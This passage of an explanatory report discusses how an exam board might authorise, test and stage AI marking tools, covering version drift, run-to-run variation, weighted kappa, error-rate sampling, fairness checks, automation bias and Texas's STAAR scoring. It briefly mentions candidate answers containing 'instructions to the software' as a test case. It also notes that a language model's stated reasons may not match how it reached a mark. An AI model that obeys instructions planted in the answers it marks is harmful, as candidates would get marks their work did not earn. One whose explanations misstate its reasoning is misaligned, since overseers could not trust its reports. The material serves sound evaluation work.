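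A pinned snapshot is also only part of what the customer receives. Abraham and Bucknall point out that a supplier can change its hidden instructions, its safety filters or the computing effort allowed per request while the model's name stays the same. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one in the safety documents. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives an example from outside marking. When the researchers requested a low level of reasoning from a pinned Anthropic model, the share of runs in which it reasoned at all fell from 59% to zero between June and August, although Anthropic documents that it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. A board should pin the version and still check its behaviour.

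#### What a new version can do to marks

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of an older model and its successor, and in all five the average mark changed by more than chance could explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than Nova Lite, which brought its marks closer to the human ones. The smallest change was 19 points.

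The two Sonnet versions ranked the essays about equally well, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.53 with the human marks, so a board that checked only correlation would have missed the shift in marks between them. On the invented board's paper, a shift of the same proportion would lower the average candidate's mark by about 5 out of 40, possibly without any serious error.

Sunkavalli's study is a preprint by one independent researcher. All the models ran on one company's platform, so some of the change may come from the platform's software. That matters little to a board, because its candidates would receive the lower marks either way.

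Changing the instructions can have a similar effect. When Sunkavalli reworded the marking guide, the models' ranking from most lenient to harshest stayed nearly the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. A board should therefore treat an edit to the prompt as a technical change, even if the new wording seems to mean the same thing.

#### When the supplier withdraws a version

Pinning a version works only while the supplier keeps it available. One of Sunkavalli's models became inaccessible partway through the study because its supplier had reclassified it as a legacy product. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The board could therefore receive notice on 1 May and lose its model on 30 June, in the middle of marking.

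The board could negotiate a later withdrawal date, so that the model stays available while candidates can appeal. It could also use an open-weight model, one whose files anyone may download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that a user with enough computing power can run a known version of such a model, and that this version is fixed by definition. The board would then need its own computers and people to run them, but no supplier could withdraw the model in June.

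The contract should also explicitly permit testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine suppliers had terms that restricted benchmarking or prohibited competitive uses in ways that might discourage outside evaluation.

### Different marks for the same answer

Even a model fixed to one version can give different marks to the same answer. A language model builds its output piece by piece, usually picking each piece at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely piece.

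In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), four OpenAI models each graded the homework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1 gave 15 of the students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than 1 point. The newer GPT-5 gave only three students the same total every time, and one student's total varied by 5 points. The class was small, but a board can't assume that a more recent model will be more consistent.

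Summary statistics can hide this variation. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), three models marked 291 criteria five times each. Their reliability coefficients ranged from 0.79 to 0.87 (1 is perfect), but the models repeated their marks exactly on only 36% to 50% of the criteria. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.98 between ten gradings of the same responses, yet for 17% of the responses the highest and lowest marks differed by at least 1.5 points out of 10. The board should ask its supplier how many answers receive a different mark on a second run, since a correlation doesn't measure this.

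Setting the temperature to 0 reduces variation between runs, but how much depends on the task and the model. Sunkavalli attributes 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variation, depending on the model, to the study's temperature of 0.7. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes repeated marking at temperature 0. Over five runs on 1,151 curriculum questions, most changes were of a single mark. Marks for 60 essays were much less stable over six runs.

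A stable mark may still be wrong. The model's rankings of the same physics essays correlated at about 0.85 between runs, but at only about 0.1 with the human ranking. Averaging several runs would not solve this, because it cannot correct a bias that recurs in all of them, as *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026) observes of music answers.

If 2% of answers receive a different mark on a second run of the tool, independently of each other, about 18% of candidates with ten answers will have at least one different mark. When the board uses the tool to check examiners' marks, this variation doesn't change results directly, but it affects who gets a second examiner. Suppose an examiner gives an answer 3 marks. If the tool gives it 1, the board sends the answer to a second examiner, and if the tool gives it 2, the examiner's mark stands. Variation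 is most likely to matter in such borderline cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, about 3% of verdicts on one set of answers changed over five runs, all of them close to the dividing line. The board should therefore state in advance that the first completed run counts, so that nobody can rerun the tool to get fewer disagreements.

### An acceptance check

The board can't inspect everything that affects the marks, so it needs a short test of whether the arrangement still behaves as it did when the director signed. Each scanning centre runs this acceptance check before it first uses the tool and after any technical change. Brant and colleagues warn that even an update meant to improve a system can make it worse.

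Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a parallel case, a trial at 12 London sites in which the software ran without affecting patients' care. The researchers tested the technical connections and the automatic checks on which cases were eligible. They also adjusted the software's decision thresholds to suit local conditions. An exam board would have to count such an adjustment as a technical change.

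Ofqual notes that exam boards write new questions for each exam and almost never try them out beforehand, so in spring there are no answers to that summer's questions, a difficulty hospitals don't have. The board can use answers to last year's questions for the check, because it only has to detect a change in the system. The board keeps these answers on paper so that each centre has to scan them again.

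| Fixed cases | Expected output | Tolerated difference |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ordinary answers, 30 from each of ten questions | The mark the tool gave most often in ten runs during the original testing | Up to 12 changed marks, none by 2 or more, and a net change of no more than 8 marks over the whole set |
| 40 answers with drawings, illegible words, Welsh text, more than 100 words or instructions to the software | No mark, and referral to examiners | None |
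| 50,000 old answers, sent in one day | A mark or referral for every answer by the end of the day | None |

The limits are based on the tool's normal variation. If an average of 6 of the 300 marks differ from the expected ones when nothing has changed, more than 12 will differ by chance in fewer than 1 check in 100. The limit on the net change catches a tool that has become slightly harsher or more lenient throughout. A net change of 8 marks over 300 answers is about a quarter of a mark on a candidate's total.

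The size of the set depends on the smallest change the board wants to detect. Re-marking 20 essays was enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change needed about 100 essays. Rare faults are harder to find. If an update spoils 1 answer in 1,000, a set of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no affected answer, even though the fault would spoil about 1,000 of the board's million answers.

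The manager of the scanning centre signs off the equipment and staffing, and a senior examiner signs off the marks. The reviewer from outside the project then signs off the whole check. The supplier may help to fix a fault but may not sign. A more accurate model could fail the check because its marks have changed. The board should accept this, since the check is meant to detect change, not to decide whether a new version needs fresh authorisation.

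### The board's conditions clause

The invented board adds the following conditions to its authorisation.

> The board may use the tool only while all of the following conditions are met. The tool uses the model snapshot, handwriting recognition version, prompt and mark scheme listed in the annex, and nobody may replace the snapshot's name with an alias. The supplier keeps the snapshot available until the board has closed all appeals from this summer's exams, and tells the board in advance of any other change that could affect marks. The temperature is 0, the tool marks each answer once, and the first completed run counts. With every mark, the board stores the scan, the recognised text, the tool's output and the model version returned. Centres use the scanner models in the annex at 300 dots per inch. The board has enough second examiners for 60,000 answers, and sets no examiner a target above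 60 answers an hour. Every scanning centre passes the acceptance check before first use and after any change to the software, prompt, settings or scanners. Examiners at a centre work without the tool until all three people have signed its check.

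## Evidence needed before the first authorisation

The acceptance check shows the invented board whether the tool still marks as it did in testing, but not whether it marked well in the first place. The director of assessment needs evidence of that before signing:

- a reference judgement for a sample of answers;
- a comparison between the tool and the examiners who mark now;
- a limit on serious errors;
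- separate results for groups of candidates;
- proof that the tool responds to the knowledge the exam should measure.

The board should gather the evidence in this order, because it can't interpret any of the later results without a sound reference judgement.

### The reference judgement

The board draws a random sample of past candidates' answers. Two senior examiners mark each answer separately, and a third settles any disagreement. The first two do not see the tool's mark or the original examiner's, because an examiner who has seen a mark tends to stay close to it. The board also keeps their separate marks, because the reference judgement is uncertain if the two examiners often disagreed.

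Ofqual, drawing on guidance from the US testing company ETS, warns that the case for a tool is often only as strong as the case for the human marks behind it. Suppose the mark scheme doesn't say whether "metal is a cold material" earns a mark for the question about the spoon. The panel will decide one way or the other, but a tool's agreement with that decision doesn't show that the tool understands conduction.

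The tool's developer must not have seen the sample. A developer who rewrites the prompt until it does well on 500 answers has fitted it to those 500. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the supplier of a scoring program for the state's reading and writing tests avoids this by keeping 15% of the human-marked answers for testing. The supplier uses 70% to build its models and the other 15% to combine them.

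Texas also tries out its questions on students in earlier years, then rebuilds its models during the exam period using live answers. The invented board must again rely on questions of the same type from past papers, so its results are provisional until the tool has marked live answers in a silent trial, where its marks affect nobody.

### Measuring agreement

Exact agreement is the percentage of answers to which two markers give the same mark. It is easy to understand, but it counts a 3 instead of a 4 as no better than a 0. It can also be high by chance. If nine in ten candidates deserve full marks on a question, a program that gives everyone full marks will reach 90%.

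The standardised mean difference shows whether the tool marks more generously than human markers. The board subtracts the average human mark from the average tool mark and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the marks spread. A value of 0 means the tool and the human markers are equally generous on average. But a tool that is too harsh on half the answers and too lenient by the same amount on the other half will also score 0.

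Quadratic weighted kappa allows for chance and gives large disagreements more weight. It is the most common measure in the research that *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviewed. The formula is:

> weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

The weight is the square of the gap between two marks, divided by the square of the largest possible gap. On a question worth 0 to 4 marks, gaps of 1, 2 and 4 marks have weights of 1/16, 4/16 and 1. Kappa is 1 when the marks are identical and 0 when they agree no better than chance.

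Suppose the panel marks 1,000 answers and gives each of the five marks to 200 of them. Tool A matches the panel except on ten perfect answers, to which it gives 0. Tool B is one mark too high on 80 answers and one mark too low on another 80, but still gives each mark to 200 answers.

The disagreement expected by chance is what we would get if we shuffled the tool's marks among the answers. There are 25 equally likely pairs of marks. Five pairs match, eight differ by 1, six by 2, four by 3 and two by 4. The squared gaps add up to 8 + 24 + 36 + 32 = 100, so the average is 4, and dividing by 16 gives 0.25. Tool A's ten extra zeros make its marks slightly uneven, but the result is still 0.25.

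| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the right mark | 990 | 840 |
| Answers 1 mark out | 0 | 160 |
| Answers 4 marks out | 10 | 0 |
| Weighted observed disagreement | 10 × 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01 | 160 × 1/16 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01 |
| Weighted disagreement expected by chance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weighted kappa | 1 − 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 0.96 | 1 − 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 0.96 |
| Exact agreement | 99% | 84% |
| Standardised mean difference | −0.03 | 0 |

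At this rate, Tool A would give zero marks to 10,000 perfect answers among the board's million, while Tool B would make no serious errors. Kappa doesn't show this difference because it is the same for both tools, and exact agreement makes Tool A look far better. The director should therefore ask for the full table of tool marks against reference marks, and a separate count of differences of 2 or more marks.

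Kappa also depends on which answers are included. Every marker gives a blank page 0, so including blank pages usually raises kappa. The Texas Education Agency removes blank, off-topic and other such answers before it calculates agreement, and the board should do the same.

### The 2012 thresholds

Testing programmes often judge these measures against thresholds from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, by Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), who worked at ETS. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list three:

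- a weighted kappa, or a correlation, of at least 0.70 between tool and human marks;
- a kappa no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human markers;
- a standardised mean difference of no more than 0.15 in either direction.

The framework also asks for the agreement and mean-difference analyses to be repeated for each relevant group of candidates.

The figure of 0.70 is based on the square of a correlation. Because 0.70 squared is 0.49, roughly half of the variation in marks is attributable to the scoring model and the rest to error. This is a convention about signal and noise, and it does not account for the harm a wrong mark does to a candidate.

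Texas uses these thresholds and also requires the rate of exact agreement to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the human rate. Every question met the criteria in spring 2024, and the program scored about 72% of 9.7 million answers on its own. None of the criteria directly limits the number of large errors, so Tool A could have passed.

The 2012 thresholds are also lenient for that purpose. Williamson and colleagues wrote them for automated scores used alongside human ones, and according to Ofqual, they thought stricter criteria might be advisable for a tool that marks alone. Texas applies the 2012 thresholds to millions of answers that no person marks.

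A difference of 0.15 also sounds smaller than it is. In the example above, the standard deviation is about 1.4 marks, so a tool can meet the threshold while marking answers 0.2 marks too low on average. If it does this on all ten questions, the average candidate loses 2 marks out of 40.

Researchers at ETS have found other weaknesses. Casabianca and colleagues examined the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, which compares the tool's marks with the average mark that many human markers would give the same answer. It is 1 if the tool predicts that average perfectly and 0 if the tool does no better than giving every answer the overall mean. For one question, the measure was only 0.25, even though the weighted kappa was 0.86 and the mean difference was 0.01, both well within the usual limits. The measure has no accepted threshold, and calculating it requires more than one human mark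 for at least some answers.

In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014) tested an arrangement like the invented board's, in which ETS's essay-scoring program e-rater checks human scores. They biased the program to simulate training on weaker candidates. The number of essays needing extra human marking rose by 5% to 8%, but agreement on the final writing score also rose. A board that monitored only final agreement would have mistaken the biased program for an improvement.

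More recent ETS guidance, as summarised by Ofqual, calls for testing organisations to justify their own thresholds for acceptability, based on the design of the test and the use of the scores, and gives no single threshold. ETS had done this for the GRE, its graduate admissions test. *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (2012) includes separate analyses to set the agreement thresholds. The invented board can keep the 2012 figures as a minimum, but it needs a separate limit for serious errors.

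### How many answers to test

If the tool marks 300 answers without a serious error, the board can be 95% confident only that its true rate of serious errors is below about 1%. A tool with a 1% rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of producing that result. A rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 serious errors in a million answers.

If none of the tested answers contains a serious error, dividing 3 by the number of answers gives an approximate upper limit on the serious error rate. The board needs about 3,000 answers without a serious error to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

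However, requiring a sample with no serious errors would often fail good tools. A tool that makes one serious error in every 5,000 answers is well within a limit of 0.1%, but it has a 45% chance of making at least one in a sample of 3,000. With 10,000 answers, the board could allow up to four serious errors and still be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The same tool would then pass about 95% of the time. If two senior examiners each marked the whole sample at 60 answers an hour, they would need about 330 hours in total. That seems reasonable for an exam with a million answers.

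If the tool makes some serious errors, the board should report a range as well as a rate. Twelve serious errors in 2,000 answers is a rate of 0.6%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 1.05%. Across a million answers, that is roughly 3,100 to 10,500 serious errors. If the limit is 1%, the tool narrowly fails, because the upper end of the interval is above the limit. But the board could argue that only the upper end matters and use a one-sided calculation, which gives 0.97% at the same confidence, so the tool would pass. Both methods are legitimate, so the board must choose one before it sees the results.

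These calculations assume that errors occur independently, but a candidate's untidy handwriting can cause marking errors in all ten of her answers. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* acknowledges a similar weakness in its intervals, which do not account for the connection between marking criteria applied to the same answer. The board can reduce the problem by taking one answer from each of 3,000 candidates, with 300 for each question. Even then, a rare fault confined to one question could easily go undetected.

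#### Evidence for a checking tool

A limit of 1% is reasonable for a tool that only checks examiners, whereas sole use would need something closer to 0.1%.

A checking tool must also find examiners' mistakes, and the measures of agreement don't show directly how often it does. If an examiner gives 3 marks to an answer worth 1, a tool that gives it 2 is only one mark out but fails to flag the error.

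A random sample of answers contains few serious marking errors. If examiners make serious errors on 1 answer in 100, a sample of 3,000 will include about 30. If the tool flags 24 of them, its detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is 61% to 92%. The board can add answers whose marks it corrected after past reviews and appeals. It should report the results for these separately, because candidates tend to appeal when a mark looks obviously wrong, and those errors may be easier for the tool to detect.

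### Results for each group

A sample large enough for all candidates together may be too small for a particular group. The earlier example had 5,000 recent arrivals among the 100,000 candidates. A random sample of 3,000 candidates would include about 150 of them, and even if the tool made no serious errors on 150 answers, its true rate of serious errors for that group could still be as high as about 2%. The board should therefore test at least 300 answers from each group it wants to examine.

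Both older scoring programs and language models have produced uneven results across demographic groups. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) describes notable differences for certain demographic groups taking the GRE. The Hechinger Report covered an ETS research exercise in which the language model GPT-4o and human markers scored essays differently by race and ethnicity. The education magazine Tes quotes a study by ETS researchers Johnson and Zhang in which a scoring algorithm "appeared to be treating different race/ethnicity groups differently".

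Ofqual recommends Johnson and Zhang's method as straightforward. The method first compares the average gap between tool and human marks across groups. It then repeats the comparison for candidates whose work is of the same standard, allowing for the randomness in human marks. The second comparison matters because groups often differ in average attainment. A tool that marks all weak answers harshly will produce a gap in the first comparison for any group with more weak answers, even if it marks equally good answers alike.

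A gap between the tool's marks and the original examiners' marks doesn't show which are wrong. If the tool marks recent arrivals more generously, the examiners may have been penalising awkward English in a science exam. The panel's blind marks can help settle this, as long as the panel doesn't see candidates' names or schools and has clear instructions on what to ignore.

The board should also sort the answers by features such as spelling, length and legibility. Ofqual notes that a tool more sensitive than examiners to spelling and grammar could disadvantage some groups. If the board has no data on which candidates are dyslexic, it can still count spelling mistakes.

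### What earns the marks

A tool's scores can match examiners' marks without measuring the qualities the examiners are judging. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2025) recounts how Project Essay Grade, the first program for scoring student essays, relied in 1966 on the fourth root of the word count. Good essays are often long, so length can predict examiners' marks quite well without any information about the argument. When researchers later invited people to trick the essay-scoring program e-rater, long and repetitive essays affected its scores.

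According to Ofqual, a board whose only evidence is agreement with examiners can claim that the tool predicts their marks, but not that it marks as they do or better than they do. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, similarly criticises a widely publicised 2012 study that reported that automated scoring was as accurate as human scoring. He argues that the study never defined the writing ability it was measuring, and that half of its samples were single paragraphs.

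Asking a language model to explain its marks doesn't solve the problem, because research cited by Ofqual has found that its stated reasons may not match how it reached the mark. Methods that highlight the words that influenced a mark haven't explained marks satisfactorily either. Ofqual's rules also require boards to consider all the admissible evidence in an answer, but Ofqual observes that without further testing, nobody could know whether a system had ignored the second half of a candidate's response.

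The board can investigate this by editing real answers and marking them again. A senior examiner first confirms what should happen to each mark.

| Edit | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Reverse a key fact, such as changing "conducts" to "insulates" | The mark falls |
| Move the creditworthy point from the beginning to the end | The mark stays the same |
| Misspell several words without obscuring the meaning | The mark stays the same |
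| Add the question text or true but irrelevant facts | The mark stays the same |
| Replace the explanation with a list of scientific terms | The answer earns no marks for explanation |
| Substitute a good answer to a different question | The mark is 0 |

These tests reveal faults that may not show up in agreement statistics. If few past candidates wrote lists of scientific terms, the tool could reward every such list without any visible effect on kappa. But lists may become common once pupils know that software is marking their work. Ofqual reports that Williamson and colleagues thought most research had wrongly ignored this change in behaviour. The danger is smaller for the invented board, because the tool's mark never becomes the result.

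### Language models on real exam answers

Recent studies suggest that language models can agree with examiners about as closely as examiners agree with each other. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, tested models on 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently. Each model received the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction. The study compared each model's average kappa with the two examiners against the kappa between the examiners.

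| Subject | Best model | Model with examiners | Examiner with examiner | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | +0.10 (0.04 to 0.14) |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | +0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) |
| Science | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | +0.06 (0.04 to 0.07) |

A model can agree with two examiners more closely than they agree with each other when each examiner's marks contain random variation. The two English examiners have a kappa of 0.65 with each other. If kappa behaves like a correlation, a marker who always gave the average mark of many examiners would have a kappa of about 0.81 with each of them, the square root of 0.65. GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.75 is closer to that figure than a second examiner's 0.65.

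The English and science figures also show a problem with the 2012 threshold of 0.70. On average, the human examiners themselves fall below it.

This is good evidence for using language models to check examiners, but weaker evidence for letting the models mark alone. All three researchers work for Medly AI, which supplied the mock exams and would benefit from favourable results. They chose the best model in each subject using the same answers they used to measure its performance, which slightly inflates the reported results, although most of the models they tested matched the examiners in maths and science. The English result depends on only eight questions. Pupils handwrote 15% of the answers on a screen, so the study didn't test scanned paper. The paper also doesn't report how often the models made large errors, so a board can't tell whether they resemble Tool A or Tool B.

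*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI and Google models on essays from Estonia's national trial exams. The data covered 781 pupils in year 9 and 764 in year 12, and two assessors had marked each essay. The models received the official marking guide but no sample answers. The paper reports performance comparable to human assessors, with scores that tended to fall within the human range.

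That is encouraging for a language with about 900,000 native speakers. But falling within the human range is a weak test when the range is wide. If one assessor gives an essay 10 points and the other gives it 18, a model passes with any score between them. Some pupils also treated the trial as a joke and wrote only a few words or a poem. The researchers kept these essays, which are probably easier to mark than serious attempts.

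Some studies compare AI marks with those of only one human marker. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) reports a concordance of 0.81 between GPT-5 and a human marker, where 1 would mean identical marks. Without a second human marker, the study cannot show whether 0.81 is better or worse than the usual agreement between human markers.

None of these results can replace the board's own test. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement was specific to the model, prompt and institution. Ofqual concludes that current evidence doesn't support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, and asks for evidence about the particular qualification, candidates and question types.

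### If examiners are unreliable too

Supporters of automated marking can reply that nobody asks human examiners to pass such tests. Marking in Estonia's real exams gives this objection some support. Two assessors mark each year 12 essay, and a third marks it if their marks differ by more than 30%. According to Karjus and colleagues, 5.5% of 7,220 essays needed a third assessor in 2023, and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. Of the 96 candidates who appealed in 2024, 60% received a higher score. People who appeal are not typical, but such a high success rate suggests that some candidates who didn't appeal also had marks that were too low.

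Some philosophers go further and argue that critics hold AI to an unfairly high standard of transparency, since human reasoning is also opaque. Ofqual sets out the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's reply that institutions are designed to correct for the limits of individual judgement. An exam board trains its examiners, standardises their marking and monitors their work. The board should therefore compare the tool with its whole current marking process, including these checks, rather than with one examiner working alone.

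An examiner and an AI tool with the same error rate can pose very different risks, because the pattern of errors matters as well as the number. An examiner who misreads the mark scheme for question 4 affects only the answers she marks, and a supervisor may notice that her marks differ from her colleagues'. If the tool makes the same mistake, it can affect all 100,000 candidates, and comparing copies of the tool will not reveal it because they all give the same marks.

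Human unreliability changes the standard of proof. The board should compare both the tool's marks and the existing marks with the panel's reference judgement on the same answers, rather than aim for perfect agreement with one examiner, which would require the tool to copy her mistakes. It also needs enough answers to show whether the tool and the examiners differ in accuracy. Suppose examiners make 30 serious errors in 3,000 answers and the tool makes 18 in the same set, all on different answers from the examiners' errors. If the two were equally accurate, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in nine.

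A fixed limit on serious errors can exclude a tool that makes fewer of them than examiners do. If examiners make serious errors on 2% of answers and the tool on 1.2%, a limit of 1% would rule out the tool and leave candidates with the worse marking. The board could avoid this by using the tool only to check examiners. It should also ask whether a question that experts so often mark wrongly belongs in a high-stakes exam, or at least whether it needs a better mark scheme.

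The invented board adds this clause to its authorisation:

The director signs only if the tool passes a test on past answers that its developer has not seen. The reviewer from outside the project selects one answer from each of 3,000 candidates, 300 for each question, and adds answers until every group in the annex has at least 300. Two senior examiners mark each answer blind, and a third settles disagreements, to produce the reference marks. To pass, the tool must make no more than 20 serious errors in the main sample of 3,000, which puts its rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and no more than the original examiners made. On each question, its weighted kappa with the reference marks must be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the original examiners'. For every group, the average gap between the tool's marks and the reference marks must be within 0.1 marks per answer of the overall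 gap. The tool must also flag at least 150 of 200 known examiner errors of 2 marks or more. A senior examiner reviews the edited answers and reports every wrong result to the director. The board fixes these limits before the test begins and publishes the results, including any failure.

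## Moving in stages from silent trial to sole use

A tool that passes the invented board's test has marked old answers well, but it has not yet marked this summer's questions in the busiest weeks of the year, alongside examiners who know it is in use. The authorisation should therefore introduce the tool in stages, each a period of use with a fixed level of reliance on it and set conditions for moving on.

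An organisation can rely on a tool at five levels.

| Level | What the tool does | What follows if it makes a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Marks live answers, but nobody who decides results sees its marks | Nothing |
| Checking | Flags answers where its mark is far from the examiner's | A second examiner may look at a correct mark |
| Advising or second marking | Shows its mark to the examiner before she decides, or supplies one of two marks that the board combines | The error may become the result, or part of it |
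| Deciding routine cases | Gives the final mark on ordinary answers and passes the rest to examiners | The candidate gets the wrong mark unless a spot check finds it |
| Sole use | Gives the final mark on every answer | The candidate gets the wrong mark unless she appeals |

For each stage, the authorisation should state the evidence needed to enter it, the maximum number of people the tool may affect, the stage's minimum length, the test for leaving it, and who can move the tool back a stage. The number of people is limited because tests usually miss faults that nobody thought to look for. The stage has a minimum length because early cases may be unusual. In an exam, for example, the first scripts to arrive may come from the best-organised schools.

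Moving a tool back a stage should be much easier than moving it forward. A senior examiner who thinks something looks wrong should be able to move the tool back the same day, without having to prove there is a fault. Moving it forward should require the test results and the director's signature. An organisation may also keep a tool at one stage permanently, and for many tools that will be the right choice.

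### Why success at one level does not prove the next

While the tool checks examiners' marks, the board learns how often the tool is wrong and how many examiner errors it finds. The board can't learn how often examiners would accept a wrong mark from the tool, because they don't see its marks at this stage. It needs to know this if it then shows them the tool's marks before they decide. A trial of this advisory use measures how well examiners mark with the tool's help, since they can do worse with it than alone.

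*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists were much less accurate when a suggestion they were shown was wrong. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

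Marking science answers is a different task, but the figures give a rough idea of what the invented board would risk. Suppose, as before, that examiners and the tool each make serious errors on 1 answer in 100, and that the tool catches three-quarters of the examiners' errors when it checks them. If second marking corrects those, about 2,500 serious errors remain in a million answers. If the tool advises instead, examiners have to catch its 10,000 errors. To do as well, they would need to overrule 7,500 of them without adding any errors of their own. If they overruled only 46%, about 5,400 would reach candidates, so moving the same tool from checking to advising would more than double the number of serious errors.

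Examiners may also defer to the tool more over time, because someone who sees only one wrong mark in a hundred has little reason to stay alert. Attentive readers in the mammography experiment had more chance to become suspicious, since nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong.

Teachers have had similar trouble. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* describes year-long pilots in which 38 UK colleges and universities tried AI tools for marking and feedback. Jisc, the education technology body that ran the pilots, found that keeping a human in the loop "can be hard to maintain in practice". The participants had more success with parallel marking, in which a person and the tool mark the same work. These early impressions support the invented board's decision to hide the tool's marks from examiners, but they come without figures, so they don't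 show how often teachers deferred to the tool.

Using the tool as a second marker prevents the examiner from deferring to it, if each marks without seeing the other's mark. But every error by the tool then affects the result. If the board averages the two marks, an error of 2 marks by the tool moves the candidate's mark by 1. Using the tool this way saves work only where two people now mark each answer, which is common for essays but not for short science questions.

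When the tool starts deciding routine cases alone, the board also loses most of its evidence about how well the tool marks. While examiners mark every answer, the board can see each disagreement with the tool. After that, it sees the tool's mistakes on routine answers only through spot checks and appeals.

### Mixed scoring in Texas

Texas has gone further than England allows, and on a very large scale. Its state tests, STAAR, start in third grade, and the results help determine the A–F grades the state gives schools and districts. A scoring program marks every written answer in English, and human scorers then mark a share of them. The Dallas Express reports that people still score all the Spanish tests, and cites an estimate that the new method saves $15 million to $20 million a year.

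Texas moved quickly, going from a study of old answers to using automated scoring to decide routine cases across the state in about a year. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), officials first told legislators of their interest in automated scoring in August 2022. They announced the change at a conference and in training for test coordinators in autumn 2023, and released the details that December. The Texas Education Agency based the method on a study of answers from spring 2023, then used it for the tests of the following school year.

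In spring 2024 the agency sent 28.2% of the answers to people, for three reasons.

| Reason for sending the answer to a person | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| The program had low confidence in its score | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| The answer or its score looked unusual | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Total | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

The human scorer does not see the program's score, and her score becomes the result. This is a good design because she cannot defer to the program, and the Texas Education Agency gets an independent score to compare with the program's. The agency promises that people will score at least 25% of answers, which also keeps trained scorers in place if the state ever needs to rely less on the program.

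However, the random check, which is the state's main source of evidence, seems to leave out essays that the program gives 0 without sending them to anyone. The program does this if, for example, an essay has eight words or fewer or consists mostly of text copied from the question. In third grade, nearly 16% of essays, about 56,000, received 0 this way. Leaving them out would explain why the check covered only 8.5% of third-grade essays instead of the planned 10%. Most of the zeros are probably right, but a child's essay can lose every mark under a rule that only the program applied.

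Success on routine cases does not support sole use. The agency reports that the program did not perform well on low-confidence answers, and takes this as a sign that the program is sending the right answers to people, which seems correct. But under sole use, the program would also have to mark about 1.6 million answers of the kind it marks worst, and its good record on the other answers would not indicate how well it would mark these.

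#### Rescoring requests

Districts and parents can request a rescore. A person rescores the answer, and the agency charges a fee unless the score changes, according to Hays Free Press. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that districts had submitted roughly 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests from one school year for rescoring, and that the scores of nearly 6,200, or 28%, had changed. In Dallas, about a third went up. The agency was still working through requests at the time.

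The review results do not measure how often the program is wrong, though critics can cite the high success rate and the agency can cite the small share of all tests changed (about 0.2%). The fee gives districts a reason to choose tests that look underscored. The agency never lowers a score on review, so a slightly more generous second scorer raises the score, while a slightly harsher one leaves it unchanged. Some of the tests may also have been scored by humans originally, and appeals against human marking often succeed too, as they did in Estonia.

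The random check is much better evidence because it includes students whose districts would never have appealed. A board that introduces a tool should still record appeals against the tool's marks separately from appeals against human marks. With such records, Texas could have shown whether its program's scores led to more successful appeals than its human scorers' did.

### Utah's prescription pilots

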